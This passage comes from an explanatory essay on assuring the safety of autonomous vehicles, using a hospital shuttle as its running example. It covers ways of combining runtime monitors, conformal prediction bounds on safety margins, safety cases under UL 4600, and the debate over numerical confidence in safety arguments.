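If they don't, the two numbers give only a range for the probability that both assumptions hold. In 100 such moments, the grip assumption fails in 10 and the detector assumption in 20. If the failures never coincide, at least one assumption fails in 30 moments, so the probability that both hold is 0.70. If all 10 grip failures fall among the 20 detector failures, perhaps because heavy rain causes both, it is 0.80. The range widens with more assumptions. Five assumptions at 0.95 each give 0.77 if they are independent and anything from 0.75 to 0.95 if they aren't.

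Shared causes therefore make the product too low when the proof needs every assumption, which is the safer error. When the proof needs only one of several assumptions, shared causes make the calculated confidence too high. If 0.9 and 0.8 are instead the confidences in two redundant sensors, and either one is enough, the chance that at least one works is 98% if they fail independently. If the better sensor fails only in weather that also disables the other, the chance is 90%, so the system fails five times as often as it would if the failures were independent.

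The 2022 paper compares five rules for combining monitors.

- The product multiplies the confidences, which gives 0.72 in the example.
- The weighted average gives more weight to the monitor whose output varies less. With equal weights it gives 0.85, which is more than the probability of both assumptions can be.
- The squared product, 0.52 here, deliberately errs on the low side.
- Logistic regression fits a curve that turns the monitors' outputs into a probability that all the assumptions hold.
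- The Bayesian rule starts from an even prior and updates it at each step, according to how often the monitors produce such outputs when the assumptions hold.

The first three don't need recordings of the monitors running together, so separate teams can build and tune the monitors. The last two need recordings of all the monitors running at once, and someone must know which assumptions held during them.

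For the product of two monitors, Ruchkin and colleagues prove a limit on the expected calibration error. If e₁ and e₂ are the monitors' own maximum calibration errors and V₁ and V₂ are the variances of their outputs, the limit is

max[4e₁e₂, √(V₁V₂) + e₁ + e₂ + e₁e₂]

With errors of 0.05 and variances of 0.04, this limit is 0.14. The corresponding limit for the average is never below 0.5, so it guarantees almost nothing. Both results rely on simplifications, mainly that the assumptions are independent given the combined confidence.

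Even the product of two monitors' confidences can overstate the probability that both assumptions hold. The paper shows that when the monitors are perfectly calibrated and the product is x, this probability may be as low as x², so a combined confidence of 0.72 guarantees only about 0.52. The bound is this low because many pairs of outputs have the same product, and the theorem has to allow for the least favourable mixture of them.

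### A car on a hill and a vehicle on the seabed

Ruchkin and colleagues tested the rules in simulation on two vehicles with neural-network controllers. The first is a car from a standard exercise, which is too weak to climb a hill directly and must first back up the opposite slope to gather speed. The car counts as safe if it reaches the top within 110 steps. The safety proof assumes a suitable combination of starting position and sensor noise, and the gentler of two hills. The simulation used the steeper hill half the time. One monitor tracked the starting position and noise, and another checked whether the last six observations fitted the equations. The team collected 2,002 runs.

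The second is a version of the pipeline vehicle without obstacles. It heads towards the pipe and must turn sharply before it comes within 10 metres. At any moment, it counts as safe if it stays between 10 and 50 metres from the pipe for the next 30 seconds. On average, a fin stuck and limited the turn in a third of the 194 runs. One monitor was a particle filter for the vehicle's position and heading, and the other was a similar check on the equations.

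The table shows how well each confidence predicted safety, averaged over 20 random splits of the data into halves for tuning and testing. "Error" is the expected calibration error. "Excess" is the largest amount by which confidence exceeded the share of safe outcomes in any bin, so a negative value means the monitor was underconfident in every bin. "Ranking" is the chance that a randomly chosen safe moment got a higher confidence than a randomly chosen unsafe one. Guessing would score 0.5.

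| Source of confidence | Car: error | Car: excess | Car: ranking | Underwater: error | Underwater: excess | Underwater: ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State monitor alone | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| Equation monitor alone | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.66 |
| Product | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.78 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Weighted average | 0.22 | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.81 |
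| Squared product | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.78 | 0.24 | −0.04 | 0.82 |
| Logistic regression | 0.13 | −0.02 | 0.76 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.83 |
| Bayesian rule | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.92 |

Every combination separated safe from unsafe moments better than either monitor alone, though for the underwater vehicle the product improved only slightly on the state monitor. The average was overconfident by more than 40 points in its worst bin on both vehicles, which is a serious fault in a safety monitor. The Bayesian rule separated safe from unsafe moments best for the underwater vehicle but was the most overconfident on the hill, so recording the monitors together doesn't guarantee a better result.

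The team recalibrated the monitors with a heavier penalty for overconfidence, which increased the product's calibration error in both systems. For the underwater vehicle, the product's excess fell from 18 points to minus 8, but its calibration error nearly tripled, to 0.31. For the car, the excess stayed at 18 points and the error rose from 0.13 to 0.22. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest treating such confidence as an early warning, not as the final judgment on safety.

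### Why low confidence in a proof does not predict failure

A critic can object that this measures the wrong thing. If the shuttle's proof assumes dry asphalt, confidence in the proof drops sharply whenever it rains, even though the shuttle usually drives through rain without hitting anyone. Ruchkin and colleagues concede the point in the 2021 paper. They present the confidence as a lower bound on the probability of safety and say low confidence need not mean that a violation is imminent.

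How loose the bound is depends on what happens when the assumptions fail. If the proof is correct and P(A) is the probability that its assumptions hold, then

P(safe) = P(A) + (1 − P(A)) × P(safe when the assumptions fail)

In Ruchkin and colleagues' two simulations, the car stayed safe in 18% of cases with broken assumptions and the underwater vehicle in 6%. At a confidence of 0.4, the probability of safety would be 0.51 for the car and 0.44 for the underwater vehicle, so the confidence is a fair estimate of it. For a shuttle that stays safe in 90% of the showers that break its proof's assumptions, the same confidence would mean a 94% chance of safety. An operator who read 0.4 as a 60% chance of an accident would overestimate the risk tenfold.

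The objection is therefore right about what the number means, but how much it matters depends on the proof. A proof that covers only perfect sensors is easy to complete, but its monitor would raise an alarm almost all the time. The rates in the simulations are low partly because of how the tests were built, since a steep hill and a stuck fin are severe problems for these vehicles. They are also low because the team started with simple models and extended them to cover more of the vehicles' safe behaviour. Engineers can do the same for the shuttle by proving it safe on wet asphalt as well, but each extension makes the proof harder to complete.

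### Predicting the margin of safety

Predictive monitoring forecasts what the vehicle will do and checks the forecast against a safety requirement, without needing a proof. The requirement must be precise enough for a computer to evaluate, and engineers often write it in signal temporal logic, a notation for conditions on quantities that change over time.

The simplest conditions compare one quantity with a limit. Let c be the shuttle's clearance, which is its distance from the nearest pedestrian minus a one-metre safety zone. The condition c ≥ 0 holds while the pedestrian is outside the zone. Longer requirements combine such conditions with "and", "or", "not", "until", "always" and "eventually", where the last three apply to a stretch of time. For example, a requirement might be "always, for the next four seconds, c ≥ 0" or "whenever the shuttle strays from its lane, it returns within five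 seconds and then stays in it for five more".

Robustness is the margin by which the vehicle meets or breaks a requirement. It follows from a few rules:

- For c ≥ 0, it is c itself.
- For "A and B", it is the smaller of the two margins. For "A or B", it is the larger.
- For "always", it is the smallest margin in the time window. For "eventually", it is the largest.

If the predicted clearances over the next four seconds are 7.0, 4.2, 2.3, 1.4 and 1.9 metres, the robustness of the "always" requirement is 1.4 metres, the smallest of these values. The vehicle meets the requirement if the robustness is positive and violates it if the robustness is negative. When a requirement combines quantities with different units, finding the smaller margin may mean comparing metres with metres per second, so engineers have to choose sensible scales.

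A predicted margin of 1.4 metres is worth little without some idea of how wrong the prediction might be. Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, get this from conformal prediction. They take recorded runs that played no part in training the predictor, predict each run from its first part, and compute

R = predicted robustness − actual robustness

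A positive R means that the prediction was too optimistic. For an acceptable error rate δ, they choose the bound C from the sorted values of R by the usual conformal rule. For a new run from the same conditions,

P(actual robustness ≥ predicted robustness − C) ≥ 1 − δ

If C is 0.9 metres, a predicted clearance of 1.4 metres gives a lower bound of 0.5 metres, and the monitor can issue a "safe" verdict. If C is 1.6 metres, the lower bound is −0.2 metres, and the monitor can't. The shuttle may still be safe, and its predicted clearance is still 1.4 metres.

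Lindemann and colleagues call this the direct method. Their indirect method bounds the error in the vehicle's predicted state at each future moment, then computes the worst margin that any state within those bounds would produce. It can show which part of a requirement is at risk and when, which helps a planner choose another path. But the bounds must hold at all H future moments together, so the method allows an error rate of only δ/H at each. With δ = 5% and 200 moments, the rate at each moment is 0.025%, and a finite bound needs at least 3,999 calibration runs, compared with 19 for the direct method.

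They tried both methods on a simulated F-16 fighter in a ground-avoidance manoeuvre. The aircraft had to stay above 750 metres for the next two seconds. They used 5,680 calibration runs and a 5% error rate. In 100 test runs, every aircraft that either method passed as safe met the requirement, and the direct bound held in 96. The indirect method gave lower estimates of the margin.

In a driving simulator, they had only 200 calibration runs for each of two learned lane-keeping controllers, so they used the direct method alone. The car had to stay near the centre of its lane through a long left turn. The bound held in 95 of 100 test runs for each controller. For one controller, the monitor wrongly classified one run as safe. These results fit the theory, although 100 runs are too few to distinguish a true rate of 95% from one a few points lower.

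The predictor forecasts the vehicle's movement and doesn't use the requirement. If the hospital widens the safety zone from one metre to two, the engineers can therefore recompute C from the same recordings without retraining anything. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023) extends the method to conditions that differ from the calibration data.

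### Margins from images

Lindemann and colleagues assume the monitor has access to the vehicle's actual state up to the present. The shuttle has only images, so the detector's errors carry over into its forecasts.

*Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to estimate the margins directly from images and calibrates it against the true margins, so the bound includes perception errors. The paper's requirements cover only the present and the recent past, such as "the way ahead has been clear for the last 16 steps", so the monitor can certify that the vehicle has been safe up to now but can't forecast whether it will stay safe.

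One calibration covers any requirement built from the basic ones with "and" and "or". "And" takes the smaller of two margins and "or" takes the larger, so if the network overestimates each basic margin by at most 0.5, it overestimates the combined margin by at most 0.5 too. An operator can therefore combine the basic requirements into a new one during a mission, and the same bound still applies.

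Requirements that cover a time window are harder to handle. The simpler of two designs estimates the current margins at each step and stores them. A requirement over the present step and the 16 before it depends on 17 estimates, so the bound has to cover the worst of 17 errors. The second design trains the network to estimate the smallest margin in the whole window, which is harder to learn but involves only one error. In a simulated crossroads with three pedestrians, the bound for the shortest window was 0.21 with the first design and 0.33 with the second. For the longest window, it was 2.25 with the first and 0.56 with the second.

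Hoxha and colleagues also used recorded traffic from Waymo, which they rendered as small overhead images. These are easier to work with than images from a camera on the vehicle. The table shows how often the second design could certify that the vehicle had met a requirement for the last 0.4 seconds. Both guarantees hold with 90% probability, the weaker one at a single randomly chosen moment and the stronger one throughout a recording of nearly nine seconds.

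| Requirement | Met | Certified, weaker guarantee | Certified, stronger guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear ahead | 100% | 96.9% | 64.1% |
| Clear ahead, left and right | 100% | 76.8% | 32.6% |
| Three safety-critical margins together | 34% | 2.6% | 0.0% |

The monitor is useful for easy requirements, but it almost never returns a positive result for the hardest one. An operator who wants assurance about a whole trip gets far fewer certificates than one who wants it about a single moment.

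False certificates are more worrying. Vehicles met another safety-critical requirement at 96% of time steps. The monitor certified 85% of all steps, and 98.5% of those certificates were correct, but it certified 31.9% of the steps at which a vehicle was breaking the requirement. The 90% guarantee held throughout because it covers all steps together and unsafe steps were rare. Buyers should therefore ask separately what share of unsafe steps a monitor certifies.

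### Several possible futures

A single bound also becomes too wide when the vehicle could do very different things next. Suppose the shuttle comes up behind a parked van. If it waits, its clearance from people on the road will be between 2 and 3 metres. If it pulls out to pass, the clearance will be between −0.5 and 0.5 metres. An interval that covers both futures runs from −0.5 to 3 metres, which includes values between 0.5 and 2 that neither would produce and doesn't show that waiting is safe. Predicting only the average path is no better, because the shuttle won't take a path between waiting and passing.

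Cairoli, Bortolussi and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Predictive Monitoring for Multi-Modal Scenarios*, compute a separate interval for each kind of future.

1. They train a generative model on recorded movements. From the vehicle's current state it produces many possible paths.
2. A classifier sorts the paths into modes, such as going straight, turning left and turning right.
3. For each mode, they compute the robustness of every path and take the 5th and 95th percentiles as a first interval.
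4. They compare such intervals with the true robustness in calibration runs of the same mode, and use conformal prediction to widen or narrow them until they reach 90% coverage.

The last step matters because a generative model may produce plausible paths but in the wrong proportions. Calibrating each mode separately also stops good predictions for common manoeuvres from hiding bad ones for rare manoeuvres.

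The table compares the average width of one interval for everything with the total width of the separate intervals, using a classifier that always identifies the mode correctly. All the tests used synthetic data. The widths are in each task's own units, so they can be compared only within a row.

| Task | One interval | Separate intervals | Lowest coverage in any mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal that settles at one of three levels | 23.20 | 10.80 | 89.9% |
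| Crossroads, no right turn | 15.37 | 7.42 | 95.3% |
| Crossroads, keep away from another car | 10.02 | 11.86 | 86.6% |
| Crossroads, both rules and a pedestrian | 15.03 | 8.46 | 92.6% |
| Robot among obstacles | 1.09 | Infinite | 86.2% |

Separate intervals were about half as wide where the modes differed sharply in safety. At the crossroads with the no-right-turn rule, the method always identified the right turn as the unsafe choice. When the only requirement was to keep away from the other car, all three manoeuvres were safe, and splitting the interval increased the total width by 18%. In the robot task, two of the four routes had too few examples for conformal prediction to set a finite bound, so the monitor gave no useful result for them. The paper says that coverage always met the 90% target in each mode, but its results include 86.6% and 86.2%.

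Separate intervals help most when the vehicle chooses the mode, because the planner can pick the safe one. The shuttle can choose to wait behind the van, but it has no control over whether a pedestrian steps off the kerb. Cairoli and colleagues simulate other people's possible movements and include them in the interval for each of the vehicle's manoeuvres. In the crossroads test with a pedestrian, this moved the interval for going straight towards negative values.

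An interval with both a lower and an upper bound also partly answers the complaint that low confidence doesn't predict failure. If the whole interval lies above zero, the monitor can certify the manoeuvre as safe. If it all lies below zero, as for the forbidden right turn, the monitor can reasonably predict a violation. An interval that spans zero, such as −0.2 to 3 metres, means only that the prediction is too imprecise to decide, and an operator's screen should show this differently from an expected collision.

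## The view that confidence must rest on a safety argument and its evidence

A monitor might correctly certify that the shuttle will keep at least a metre away from everyone for the next four seconds, but the hospital could still be wrong to let it carry patients. A metre may not be enough for someone who walks with a frame. The recorded runs behind the certificate may all date from summer, and a mechanic may have knocked the camera last week. The monitor doesn't check any of these things, so they don't change its output.

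Some safety engineers hold that a confidence number means little until people know which claim it supports, what the claim assumes and what decision depends on it. A figure of 97% could be the share of pedestrians that the detector found in last year's test images, or a manager's degree of belief that the whole service is safe. Someone deciding whether to open the service needs a justified version of the second number. Better calibration of the first won't provide it, because that requires an argument that other people can read and challenge.

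### Whose confidence, in which claim

In *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, a paper for the US Institute for Defense Analyses, Tate (2021) proposes that people stop talking about "trust" in autonomous systems as if it were one thing. Tate defines a system as trustworthy if it dependably does its job well and avoids doing undesirable things when used correctly, and if the people it is meant to work with dependably use it correctly. By this definition, a self-driving car that sometimes needs a person to act decisively after hours of boredom can't be trustworthy.

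A system may be trustworthy without anyone knowing it. Tate compares machine learning to early civil engineering, when it was often easier to build a bridge than to know how much weight it could carry. He therefore calls a system "assured" only when the relevant authorities have enough justified confidence to authorise its use in specified contexts. The confidence required depends on who is deciding and on the risks and benefits they see.

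Instead of asking how to make people trust the shuttle, its engineers would then write a list like this one (the entries are illustrative).

| Who needs confidence | In what claim | On what evidence | How much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transport regulator | The shuttle injures no more people per kilometre than the minibus it replaces | Hazard analysis, trials, incident records | High, because the public bears the risk |
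| Hospital | The service is safe and worth its cost | The regulator's decision, a pilot, maintenance costs | Enough to sign a contract |
| Remote operator | The shuttle will stop by itself in the current conditions | Training, trials of the control screen, past alarms | Enough to know when to step in |
| Pedestrians | It behaves predictably at crossings | Demonstrations, a public incident record | Varies from person to person |

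Evidence that persuades one group may be worthless to another. When American Airlines brought back the Boeing 737 Max, it publicised that the captain's wife and the first officer's mother were on the first flight. Tate points out that this was irrelevant to regulators but might well have reassured the public. He objects to calls for "transparency" on similar grounds, since an explanation that helps an operator generally won't satisfy a regulator.

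The flight also shows that evidence tailored to its audience may convince people even when it is weak. Tate asks for evidence that is both valid and compelling, but his list of stakeholders can't ensure validity, so someone has to examine how the evidence supports the claim.

### A safety case for the shuttle

A safety case sets out the argument that a system is safe, along with the supporting evidence. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) traces the practice to a British committee of the 1970s, which observed that detailed safety rules hadn't made workplaces safe. The rules encouraged people to comply without thinking and often went out of date soon after taking effect. Britain began to require operators to assess their own risks and justify their precautions. A report by the research institute SRI describes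 the explicit argument as the main novelty of safety cases, because standards essentially specify only the evidence that a developer must produce.

The argument starts from a claim about the system and divides it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. Koopman (2021), an automated-vehicle safety specialist, gives the example of a vehicle that avoids pedestrians because it detects them and then drives around them or stops. For the shuttle, the claim might be that it doesn't hit pedestrians on campus roads at up to 8 m/s, by day or dusk and without snow. The engineers support this with three smaller claims, whose details are also illustrative.

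| Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The detector reports anyone in the shuttle's path at least 15 metres ahead | Labelled images from the campus, track tests with dummies | The lens is clean, and the images represent the people on campus |
| The planner orders full braking for everyone the detector reports in the path | Simulation, code review | The detector's positions are accurate to within a metre |
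| The shuttle stops within 12 metres of that order | Brake tests on wet and dry roads | Tyres and brake pads are within their wear limits |

The claims about the detector, planner and brakes can all be true and the shuttle can still hit someone who steps off the kerb 8 metres ahead. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote templates for safety arguments about autonomous systems, use "side claims" to justify inferring a larger claim from smaller ones. Here the side claim would be that nobody enters the road less than 15 metres ahead, which is plainly false at a hospital. Test scores for the three components would not have revealed this gap. The engineers could limit the shuttle to 5 m/s beside busy pavements, so that it stops in about 5.6 metres, and restrict the main claim to people who step out further away than that. The regulator could then see the remaining risk and decide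 whether to accept it.

Bloomfield and colleagues also ask engineers to look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a track test in which the detector missed a wheelchair user. An undercutting defeater only weakens the support for the claim. For instance, if the people who labelled the test images overlooked pedestrians in deep shadow, the detector's score is too high, but the detector may still be good enough. The engineers answer each defeater with new evidence or a narrower claim, and the answer becomes part of the case.

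Koopman (2024) defines a safety case as an argument that safety engineering has ensured a system meets a comprehensive set of safety constraints. The risk to pedestrians would therefore be only one branch of the shuttle's safety case, which would also have to cover its doors, its battery and the loss of the radio link to the operator.

### Checking the argument after launch

UL 4600, a US standard for the safety of fully autonomous vehicles, appeared in April 2020. Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* explains that the standard focuses on the quality of the safety argument instead of prescribing technology or tests. UL 4600 requires an independent assessor, who mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* notes that this assessor need not come from outside the company.

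ANSI/UL 4600 requires companies to keep checking the safety case through safety performance indicators. Each indicator is a measured quantity with a threshold, tied to a particular claim in the case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim no longer holds as written. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) distinguishes leading indicators, such as the number of pedestrians that one sensor fails to detect, from lagging ones, such as collisions.

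Suppose the shuttle's safety case allows the detector to report 1 pedestrian in 500 later than it should, and in October the rate rises to 4 in 500. Nobody has been hurt, and the detector's average accuracy may have barely changed, but one of the claims that justified the service is now false. The engineers have to repair the detector or restrict the service, perhaps to daylight. Waymo similarly imposed weather restrictions after its first incident with standing water, although in that case the warning was the road incident itself.

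Measuring the rate is harder than setting the threshold. The shuttle can't count the pedestrians it never detected, so someone has to label a sample of recordings or compare the camera with another sensor. That takes days, which is too slow when an aircraft is drifting off a runway and must be corrected within seconds.

### A running probability for one claim

In *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020) compute the probability that a claim about a system is true, and update it while the system operates. They call this probability an assurance measure. They apply it to an uncrewed aircraft taxiing along a runway. A neural network uses images from a wing-mounted camera to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading error, and a conventional controller steers. The claim is that the nose wheel stays within 2 metres of the line.

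The calculation divides the width of the runway into nine strips, seven of which lie within the 2-metre limit. A dynamic Bayesian network, a model of how linked probabilities change over time, estimates the probability that the aircraft is in each strip. It uses the aircraft's probable position a moment earlier, the estimates that determined the steering, the current image, and an alarm for images unlike the training data. The assurance measure is the sum of the probabilities for the seven inner strips, which came to about 0.95 in one test. Running the model forward without new images gives a forecast for the next two seconds.

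If the probability of being outside the limit reaches 30%, the claim fails. The aircraft uses the measure to decide whether to continue, slow down or stop. Asaadi and colleagues chose 30% with their industrial partner, using engineering judgement, to keep the aircraft on the runway without stopping it too often.

They tested the model in a flight simulator against the simpler method of accepting the camera network's estimate as correct. The last two rows are for a version of the camera network trained in different conditions.

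| Test conditions | Violations caught by camera network | Violations caught by assurance measure | Safe moments passed by camera network | Safe moments passed by assurance measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, 07:30 | 95% | 100% | 85% | 100% |
| Clear, 10:15 | 87% | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| Overcast, 07:30 | 85% | 100% | 87% | 100% |
| Overcast, 12:15 | 1% | 99% | 100% | 80% |
| Clear, 11:45 | 20% | 80% | 100% | 98% |

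On the overcast midday run, the camera network almost never detected that the aircraft had left its permitted strip. The assurance measure nearly always did, but it also rejected a fifth of the safe moments. Some of the improvement may simply come from analysing the images a second time, since the model includes its own image classifier, trained on simulated images with known positions. The measure also covers only one claim. Asaadi and colleagues treat obstacles on the runway separately, and they would change the written argument only between missions, because its main purpose is to convince people.

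### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty about traffic cones

In *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, Herd and Heinemann (2026) feed an indicator directly into the confidence attached to a claim in the written argument. Their example is a learned detector that finds traffic cones so that a car can recognise roadworks.

Subjective Logic, the framework they use, divides confidence in a claim into belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, which add up to 1. With r observations that support the claim and s that count against it,

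b = r / (r + s + W), d = s / (r + s + W), u = W / (r + s + W)

W is usually 2 for a claim that is either true or false. With no observations, u is 1, and it shrinks as evidence accumulates. To get a single probability, one divides u between b and d according to a prior assumption, normally half to each, which gives b + u/2. A claim with b = 0.5 and d = 0.5 therefore has the same probability, 0.5, as one with u = 1, but the first has a lot of conflicting evidence and the second has none.

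In testing, the detector found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a hit rate of 95.66%. The formulas give a belief of 0.9558, a disbelief of 0.0434 and an uncertainty of 0.0008. That uncertainty depends only on the number of cones. It would be just as small if every picture had been taken on the same sunny afternoon, so Herd and Heinemann add uncertainty for doubts about the quality of the data.

This greatly reduces how much the test counts. Suppose, for illustration, that the engineers raise the uncertainty u to 0.10 and shrink belief and disbelief in proportion, to about 0.86 and 0.04. An uncertainty of 0.10 is what 18 observations would give, so 2,440 cones of doubtful quality now count only as much as 18 good ones. How much uncertainty to add is a matter of judgement.

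While the car drives, the monitor checks frames in groups of ten. A frame counts as a violation if the detector misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. If none of the ten frames is a violation, the indicator has a belief of 10/12, or 0.83, and an uncertainty of 0.17. If three are violations, belief is 0.58 and disbelief is 0.25.

The update then has two steps. The first combines the group's evidence with the earlier evidence for the claim, which amounts to adding the counts. The second is a penalty that moves some of the claim's belief to disbelief, in proportion to the disbelief in the indicator. The penalty doesn't change uncertainty, because uncertainty represents a lack of evidence and a violation is evidence against the claim.

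The table shows an illustrative claim that starts with a belief of 0.90, based on 90 successes and 8 failures. The example uses the simplest penalty of this kind, in which the share of belief moved equals the indicator's disbelief.

| Next ten frames | Belief after adding counts | Belief after the penalty | Clean groups needed to return to 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No violations | 0.91 | 0.91 | None |
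| One violation | 0.90 | 0.83 | 9 |
| Three violations | 0.88 | 0.66 | 27 |

The middle column shows why Herd and Heinemann depart from Bayesian updating, the standard way to revise a probability as evidence arrives. For counts like these, a Bayesian update stops after the first step. One violation among ten frames has no effect on a belief of 0.90, since the claim already allowed for about that many failures. If the claim had started from only seven successes and one failure, the same ten frames would raise belief from 0.70 to 0.80. These are reasonable estimates of how often the detector works, but Herd and Heinemann want every violation to lower confidence in the claim immediately and good frames to restore it slowly. The simple penalty in the table is too weak for a claim with little evidence behind it, because belief would still rise from 0.70 to 0.73 after those ten frames.

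The result is better read as an alarm level, because it no longer estimates a frequency. A belief of 0.66 after three bad frames doesn't mean that the detector works 66% of the time, and nobody could check its calibration by counting how often the detector works. Herd and Heinemann suggest, for example, that a fleet operator might call for more human oversight when disbelief passes a limit, and wait until a drop has lasted for some time before acting, to avoid constant switching.

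The detector ran in a driving simulator. In one scene it missed several cones, probably because some hid others, and belief in the claim dropped and then slowly recovered. By the end, both uncertainty and belief were lower than at the start. In another run, repeated violations made an initially uncertain but favourable opinion more certain and less favourable. A run without violations raised belief, and a short night-time run left much of the uncertainty in place because it produced too little evidence.

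The method behaved as designed, but these runs don't show that the updated confidence predicts failures. The simulator also supplied the true position of every cone, which a car on a real road wouldn't have. Herd and Heinemann assume that successive groups of frames are independent, although frames a moment apart are nearly identical, so one easy stretch of road can count as a lot of evidence. A more basic flaw is that the published procedure counts a frame with no cones in range as a success, so confidence in the cone detector could rise as the car drives down a road with no cones.

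### From model scores to evidence about the system

Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, want engineers to build safety arguments for systems that contain large general-purpose models. They call for a shift from evaluating models to assuring whole systems. They argue that a model's strong benchmark performance doesn't establish that the system around it behaves correctly, since information can be lost each time one part passes its output to the next.

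On the shuttle, the detector might output "signpost 0.55, pedestrian 0.37" and the software might pass on only the more likely label, so the planner would treat the object as definitely a signpost. If the object were a pedestrian, even a planner proven safe would be working from a wrong description of the scene. Zheng and colleagues propose that each connection between components carry the uncertainty, the source of the information and the conditions under which that information is valid, and that a component report "unknown" when those conditions fail.

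They would write these conditions as contracts. The detector's contract might be that it locates pedestrians to within a metre in adequate light and with a clean lens. The planner's contract might be that it keeps the shuttle clear of people if positions are accurate to within a metre. The detector's guarantee satisfies the planner's assumption, so the two contracts together support a claim about the vehicle. If the hospital replaces the detector, the engineers may only need to show that the new one fulfils the old contract.

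Zheng and colleagues oppose reducing the evidence to a single confidence score. A proof, a simulation and a month of road records differ in strength and fail for different reasons, so they would keep them separate and state what each depends on. A change in the weather might invalidate the data behind one alarm threshold even though the shuttle is still safe, and a good safety case would show which claims rely on that threshold. The paper is a research agenda and reports no experiment showing that the approach makes vehicles safer. The rest of the approach also depends on combining different kinds of evidence into a defensible claim about the system, which the paper lists as an unsolved problem.

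*Toward Maturity-Based Certification of Embodied AI* (Darling, Hesu et al., 2026) offers a simpler scheme that grades the evidence. It proposes maturity levels for each quality a physical AI system should have, and sketches five levels for robustness.

| Level | Evidence of robustness |
|---|---|
| 1 | A few test scenarios and informal claims |
| 2 | Documented scenarios that cover the identified operating conditions |
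| 3 | Systematic tests, with measurements used to choose scenarios and put bounds on performance |
| 4 | Statistical guarantees, such as conformal prediction, checked across the operating conditions, with monitoring during operation |
| 5 | Proofs about components that combine into guarantees for the whole system, with formally verified responses to violations |

A buyer can ask for a given level, but the levels measure how well the engineers know the system, not how well it performs. For example, a company could have excellent statistical evidence that its shuttle often fails at dusk. Level 4 can also rest on a guarantee that covers a detector's label sets but not the vehicle's behavior.

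Darling and colleagues are applying the idea to a system that detects drones. Its predictions were more often wrong when its uncertainty was high, which is encouraging. But they haven't decided how uncertain the system must be before it raises an alarm, or how to turn "high uncertainty in forested terrain at dusk" into a maturity score.

### Whether a number for an argument is arbitrary

Two engineers who read the same safety case may put their confidence in it at 0.9 and 0.99, with no experiment to show who is right. Graydon and Holloway examined twelve techniques proposed for calculating such a number, some using Bayesian networks and others using belief, disbelief and uncertainty. They reproduced the published examples where they could, then looked for variations that gave implausible answers, and found some for nine of the twelve techniques. Only two techniques had any empirical assessment,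 and the usual support was a worked example with a plausible result.

One technique on their list takes a weighted average, which can stay fairly high even when an essential claim is false. Suppose the shuttle's engineers have a confidence of 0.97 in the detector claim, 0.99 in the planner claim, 0.99 in the brake claim and 0.98 in the side claim that connects them. With equal weights, the average is 0.98. If the engineers then discover that the brakes don't work at all, their confidence in the brake claim drops to 0, but the average falls only to 0.74.

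Graydon and Holloway conclude that techniques for calculating confidence in an argument need more validation before anyone recommends them as part of the basis for putting a critical system into service. They don't rule out such calculations, but they worry that people will trust a result more than they should because it looks precise. The objection also applies to Herd and Heinemann's method, which relies on the same kind of logic and has so far produced plausible graphs from one simulator.

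Defenders of numerical confidence measures reply that engineers already make graded decisions without them. Rushby (2017) points to DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, which sets 71 objectives for the most critical software and 26 for the least critical level he lists. Dropping 45 objectives presumably reduces confidence, and he argues that engineers need some measure of that reduction.

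Asaadi and colleagues accept much of the criticism. They say earlier methods, including one of their own, focused on the structure of the argument and relied on subjective inputs that are hard to validate. Their assurance measure instead models the aircraft, so they can compare the measure with the aircraft's true position. This answers the criticism for claims that engineers can check against measurements, but not for a claim such as "the list of hazards is complete".

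Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby defend a simpler calculation for the whole argument, which slides by Bloomfield for the consultancy NCC Group (2024) describe as a conservative sum of doubts. If d₁ to dₙ are the doubts about each claim, meaning the probabilities that it is false, then

P(all the claims hold) ≥ 1 − (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ)

This is true whether or not the claims fail independently. For the shuttle, the doubts are 0.03, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.02, so the probability that the whole argument holds is at least 0.93. If the brakes don't work, the doubt about them is 1 and the bound falls to zero, as it should. Bloomfield and Rushby say their approach avoids the implausible results that Graydon and Holloway found in other approaches.

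The arithmetic is sound, but the bound weakens in large arguments. With 50 claims that each carry a doubt of 0.02, it is already zero. The inputs are also partly guesses. Bloomfield and colleagues call the calculation of confidence a research topic, and expect that in many situations engineers will judge in words whether any serious doubts remain.

The NCC Group slides therefore use the numbers only to explore assessments and trade-offs, while the evaluators give their verdict in a written judgement. Even a guess can be informative when used this way. If doubling the 0.03 doubt about the detector would change the hospital's decision and doubling the doubt about the brakes would not, the engineers should spend their next month on the detector, photographing pedestrians at dusk.

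## The view that an informed operator should decide when to rely on the system

Some engineers think the person who supervises a system should decide when to rely on it, and that the main use of confidence estimates is to inform her. She may know things that the safety case doesn't cover. A safety case may establish that the shuttle is safe enough to run by day and at dusk, but it won't cover the fire drill that the hospital has just moved to four o'clock, which will bring two hundred people onto the road. The remote operator knows about the drill because someone rang the control room. These engineers also argue that it is unfair to blame the operator for a decision she had no means of making well. If the shuttle hits someone, investigators will ask what she did, as they did after the Tempe crash.

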